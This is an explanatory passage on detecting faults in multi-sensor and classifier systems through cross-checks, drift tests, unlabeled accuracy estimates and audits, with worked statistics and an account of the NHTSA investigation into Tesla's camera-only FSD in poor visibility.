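Antonante and colleagues call a system κ-diagnosable if its checks always identify the faulty modules as long as there are at most κ of them. Their theorem covers checks that compare two modules at a time and may give either result when both are faulty. If each of N modules can fail in one way, and H_i is the set of checks that involve module i, two of the conditions are

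$$\kappa\le\frac{N-1}{2},\qquad \kappa\le\min_i |H_i|$$

Fewer than half of the modules may be faulty, and every module must take part in at least κ checks. The checks must also link the modules widely enough that no large group is tested only against itself. Checks between two modules can never identify a fault. Checks among three can identify one fault, and checks among five can identify two, even if the five form a ring and only neighbours are checked against each other.

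Having many modules can give a false sense of security, because one fault often spreads. Suppose the camera misses a car, and the fusion module, which gives the camera a high weight, drops the car from the merged list. The camera and the merged list agree, while the laser disagrees with the camera. In the table above, this pattern indicates a faulty laser, so a monitor that assumed a single fault would identify the laser as faulty when it was the only module that was right. Antonante and colleagues' example avoids this by assuming that a wrong input does not necessarily make the fusion module fail. An engineer can't take that for granted, because a fusion module is meant to pass on what its inputs contain.

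Real checks also make mistakes, so the same work includes a bound for a monitor that is sometimes wrong. If a monitor decides which of N failure modes are present, and makes an average of ĥ wrong decisions per case on n labelled cases, then with probability 1 − δ its long-run average h satisfies

$$h\le\hat{h}+N\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For six failure modes, 1,000 cases and 95% certainty, the added term is 0.26, so a monitor that made 0.10 mistakes per case in testing would make at most 0.36 in service. The proof holds only if the labelled cases were not used to train the monitor and service conditions match the test. In simulated drives with Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, the monitors usually ran in under five milliseconds and gave enough warning to stop the car before a collision in realistic scenarios.

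### When disagreement rises

A check between channels will fail now and then even in a healthy system, so a change in the failure rate is often more informative than a single failure. Suppose two channels normally disagree on 4% of cases, and one day they disagree on 70 cases out of 1,000, or 7%. If the cases are independent, the standard error of the daily rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.04\times0.96}{1000}}=0.0062$$

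or 0.62 percentage points. The rise of three points is 4.8 standard errors, which chance alone would almost never produce. With 100 cases a day, the same rise would be only 1.5 standard errors, and the operator would have to wait for more data.

Real cases are rarely independent, because a wet day affects all of them. If the weather normally causes the daily rate to vary with a standard deviation of one point, the total standard deviation is 1.18 points and the rise is only 2.5 standard deviations. The operator should therefore estimate normal variation from past days, not from the formula alone.

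The rise also gives a lower limit on the number of errors. If each case has two possible answers, exactly one channel is wrong whenever the two disagree, so their error rates must add up to at least 7%. The total could be much higher, because the count of disagreements excludes cases in which both channels are wrong.

### Drift tests and broken pairs

A drift test compares recent inputs with a reference set from a period when the system worked well. A common choice, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, compares one measured quantity, such as image brightness. For every possible value, it computes the share of images in each set that fall below that value. The result is the largest gap between the two shares. With 1,000 images in each set, a gap above about 6 percentage points would occur by chance 5% of the time.

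Such a test detects changes whether or not they do harm. A new scanner with brighter images may set it off without affecting any diagnosis. With 100,000 images in each set, the limit falls to 0.6 points, and the test will flag differences too small to matter. Running many tests also adds false alarms. If an operator tests 50 independent quantities each day at the 5% level, there will be at least one false alarm on 92% of days when nothing has changed.

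Drift tests that check each channel separately can also miss a complete failure of fusion. If a hospital's software swaps two patients' scans, each scan arrives with the other patient's notes, but the day's full set of scans and full set of notes are unchanged. Every average, histogram and drift test on a single channel therefore gives exactly the same result as it would without the swap. The fault is in the joint distribution, which is how often each kind of scan occurs with each kind of notes.

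To detect mismatched inputs, a monitor has to compare something that both inputs contain. Suppose a classifier infers a patient's sex from a chest X-ray with 98% accuracy, and half of the patients are women. Among 1,000 patients on a normal day, about 20 results will contradict the recorded sex. If a queue fault shifts 100 scans by one place, so that each is paired with the wrong patient's record, about half of those will contradict the recorded sex. The total rises to around 68, almost 11 standard errors above normal.

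A single swap is much harder to find this way. If the two patients are the same sex, the check will probably pass. Otherwise, the swap adds two contradictions to the usual 20, and somebody has to look at all 22. Comparing the patient identifier in the image file with the one in the record would catch nearly every swap, as long as the file carries the right identifier.

A similar timing fault can occur in vehicles. If the software pairs each camera frame with a radar reading from 0.2 seconds earlier, each stream looks normal on its own, but a car approaching at 20 m/s will be 4 m closer in the camera frame than in the radar reading. Comparing the two positions can detect this fault, but drift tests on the separate streams cannot.

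### Estimating accuracy without the right answers

The simplest way to estimate accuracy without labels is to average the system's confidence, which gives the correct figure if the system is calibrated. This estimate fails when conditions change, as with the vehicle classifier that was overconfident in fog. Agreement between channels gives another estimate, which does not rely on stated confidence.

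Suppose three detectors answer the same yes-or-no question, with accuracies p₁, p₂ and p₃, and their errors are independent. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

$$A_{12}=p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

This rearranges to 2A₁₂ − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1). The three pairs give three such equations, which an engineer can solve for each accuracy:

$$2p_1-1=\sqrt{\frac{(2A_{12}-1)(2A_{13}-1)}{2A_{23}-1}}$$

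If the agreement rates are 86%, 77% and 74%, the three detectors' accuracies come out as 95%, 90% and 80%. The square root also has a negative solution, so one has to assume that the detectors do better than chance. The method needs no labels, but it depends completely on the detectors' errors being independent.

Suppose fog now affects a tenth of the cases. In fog, all three detectors give the same answer, which is right half the time. Otherwise they perform as before.

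| Detector | Accuracy before | Accuracy with some fog | Estimate with some fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 90.5% | 95.4% |
| 2 | 90% | 86.0% | 91.2% |
| 3 | 80% | 77.0% | 82.3% |

All three detectors have become worse, yet their estimated accuracy has risen. Monitoring disagreement would be equally misleading, because the first two detectors now disagree on 12.6% of cases, down from 14%. Errors that the channels share count as agreement, which the method treats as a sign of accuracy. An unexpected fall in disagreement therefore deserves as much attention as a rise.

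### Auditing confident answers

Only checking a system's answers against the correct ones can detect errors that its input channels share. In the selective prediction described earlier, doctors already review the uncertain cases. The silent failures are among the confident answers that nobody reviews, so an audit should draw a random sample from those answers.

Suppose reviewers check 300 such answers and find no errors. The error rate need not be zero. If it were p, the chance of finding none would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, and the largest rate for which that chance is still 5% is

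$$p=1-0.05^{1/300}=0.0099$$

The audit therefore bounds the error rate at about 1%, with 95% confidence. With no errors, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases. If the system gives 10,000 confident answers a day, as many as 100 of them could still be wrong. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without an error. A single error among the 300 cases would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

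The calculation assumes that the reviewers notice every error. If they miss one in five, the bound becomes 1.2%. A reviewer who sees the system's answer before forming an opinion may miss more.

The bound is also an average over the cases in the sample. If 1% of those cases come from foggy days, the sample contains about three, and three correct answers are compatible with an error rate in fog of up to 63%. An operator who is worried about fog, or about cases in which one channel was missing or damaged, has to sample each kind of case separately.

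Some correct answers arrive in time, but seldom for a random sample of cases. Suppose a model examines 1,000 patients and flags 100, and biopsies confirm the disease in 80 of them. Another 20 patients have the disease, but the model did not flag them and nobody took a biopsy. The hospital's records show that 80% of the model's flags were correct and contain no missed cases, even though the model missed a fifth of the patients with the disease. Testing a few unflagged patients at random is the only way to discover such misses before the patients return with symptoms.

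### Tesla's cameras and reduced visibility

When a system loses an input, its monitor has less information for detecting failures. Tesla's driver assistance once used both cameras and radar, but in mid-2021 the company began to rely on cameras alone, an approach it calls Tesla Vision. It also developed a degradation detection system, software meant to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver. Without radar, that software could no longer compare the camera data with radar data.

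The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has been investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software since 17 October 2024. FSD steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must stay ready to take over. The investigation initially covered four crashes in reduced visibility and 2.4 million vehicles. On 18 March 2026, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) closed the preliminary stage with nine crashes on record, one of them fatal. A second NHTSA paper with the same title and date opened an engineering analysis of an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. NHTSA has to complete this stage before it can seek a recall, according to a Reuters report in Malay Mail.

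NHTSA's papers describe an "alleged defect" in which the software fails to detect degraded vision and to warn the driver appropriately, but the agency has not found that the cars have a defect. It has found that, in the crashes it has reviewed, the software did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, and in each of these FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

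NHTSA says the data "raise concerns" about both the original software and an updated version. It also believes that crashes may have gone unreported, because Tesla described limits in its data and labelling that prevented the company from identifying crashes uniformly. The agency is reviewing six more recent incidents as potentially related.

Tesla began work on the update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of 28 November 2023 to NHTSA. Tesla's own analysis concluded that the update, if installed at the time, may have affected three of the nine crashes, though it would not necessarily have prevented them. This suggests that the update would have made no difference to the other six. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or to which cars.

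Tesla's public account is more optimistic. On an earnings call in April 2025, the company said it had developed a "direct photon-counting" technique that eliminates the degradation caused by glare. This may be true of the cameras, but it does not cover fog or dust. Tesla has also argued, in court and to regulators, that it repeatedly tells drivers to be ready to intervene at all times. *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*, a report carried by the Canadian privacy association FIPA, describes this defence in connection with a separate FSD investigation. The argument has some force where a driver can see the hazard, but drivers may not know that the cameras have stopped detecting it, which is what the warning software is meant to tell them.

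Outsiders can check little of this. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reported that the investigation's public page held 55 documents, nearly all of which were either fully redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that one of Tesla's answers has no public version.

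On 2 July 2026 the regulator sent Tesla 24 further requests. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks, among other things, for:

- everything connected with an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers particularly relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of a camera-only system;
- the reasons for a change in 2024 that turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime;
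- the number of correct alarms, false alarms and missed conditions for two versions of the warning software;
- any changes that reduced false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, and what they cost in missed detections;
- Tesla's view of 15 public statements, including one that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions".

The answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the requests, including the one about the radar document. As of 5 December 2026, NHTSA had announced neither a recall nor the end of the investigation.

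### The dispute over removing radar

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, explained the change in a post quoted in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, writing that vision had become so good that radar reduced the signal-to-noise ratio. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) quotes private messages in which he predicted that cameras alone would be safer than cameras with radar. He conceded that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", but said no such radar existed at the time.

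Electrek, which is openly critical of Tesla, responds that high-resolution radars did exist and are now common. It adds that Tesla's engineers reportedly warned Musk that rain or sun could blind the cameras and cause crashes. Electrek overstates its evidence when it says Musk admitted that radar with vision is safer, because he conceded this only for a kind of radar he considered unavailable. Electrek also expects the "Radar Saves Us" document to show that Tesla knew of a safety gap. It may, but the document's contents are not public, and its title is weak evidence of what it concludes.

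Musk is right in general that a second input can make a system worse. The sensor whose stated variance was too small did this, and so did adding audio to the networks that recognised actions in video.

In both cases, though, the harm came from how the system combined its inputs. A sensor too coarse to improve an estimate can still show that the estimate is wrong. Kang and colleagues' results support using a sensor this way, since nearly all the disagreements between laser and camera that they inspected revealed a real error. They also used the laser's detections as training labels for the camera network, which raised its score from 10.6 to 14.1. These figures do not carry over directly to ordinary car radar, which gives a much coarser picture than a laser scanner.

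The usefulness of a disagreement between camera and radar depends on the conditions. Suppose a car approaches 10,000 stopped vehicles in clear weather and another 10,000 in glare or fog. The radar detects 90% of the vehicles that the camera misses, and it also reports 200 nonexistent obstacles in each set of 10,000 approaches.

| | Clear weather | Glare or fog |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles the camera misses | 10 | 1,000 |
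| Of these, vehicles the radar detects | 9 | 900 |
| False radar reports | 200 | 200 |
| Share of radar-only reports that are real | 4% | 82% |

In clear weather, a car that braked at every radar report would brake unnecessarily 22 times for each vehicle it avoided. In glare, most of the reports would be real. If 1% of driving takes place in glare or fog, about 8% of all radar-only reports are real, and an engineer looking at that overall figure would reasonably conclude that the radar was mostly noise. Both sides could be describing the same sensor, one on average and the other in the conditions of the nine crashes. A system that gave the radar more weight when the cameras were performing poorly would get most of the benefit, but it would first have to detect the cameras' poor performance.

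The numbers in the table are invented, and the public record contains no real ones. Nine crashes without a comparison group cannot show that radar would have prevented any of them, or that cars with radar crash less often in fog. Answers to some of NHTSA's requests could provide the missing data. The agency has asked for any tests in reduced visibility from before and after the 2021 change, comparisons between configurations, and the distances at which the system detects and classifies objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare.

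### The delay between degradation and alarm

NHTSA's main finding about the crashes it reviewed concerns timing. A monitor that raises an alarm half a second before every collision has a detection rate of 100% but is of no use to the driver. A better measure is the delay between an input degrading and the alarm sounding.

The July request covers how long the software takes to recognise an obscured view after the obstruction first appears, how long it then takes to decide whether to stay engaged, and when it alerts the driver. It also covers the time between the last visibility alert and the impact in each crash.

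Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) when fog begins to hide the road. The software needs three seconds to recognise the fog and one more to sound an alert, and the driver needs two seconds to react. The car covers 180 m in that time and another 64 m under hard braking, for a total of 244 m, so it could not stop in time for a stationary truck 200 m ahead. If the software recognised the fog in one second, the car would stop after 184 m.

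An operator can calculate the delay in advance for a system that handles cases in batches. For the two channels that normally disagree on 40 of 1,000 daily cases, an alarm set three standard errors above that number goes off at 59 or more disagreements in a day. If the cases are independent, a healthy system will trigger it a little less than once a year.

| New rate of disagreement | Chance of an alarm each day | Average days to the alarm | Extra disagreements by then |
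|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11% | 9 | 90 |
| 6% | 57% | 1.7 | 35 |
| 7% | 93% | 1.1 | 32 |

The smallest fault does the most damage because it goes unnoticed the longest. Lowering the alarm threshold would shorten the delay but cause more false alarms. Hospital staff and drivers may learn to ignore these, as pilots may learn to ignore false terrain warnings.

Before release, an engineer can measure a monitor's delay by adding fog, glare or a frozen image to recorded data at a known moment and timing the alarm. The results should include the slowest cases as well as the average, because a monitor that usually reacts within a second but sometimes takes ten will fail in those slow cases. They should also include the rate of false alarms on undamaged recordings, because a monitor that sounded constantly would show no delay without detecting any faults.
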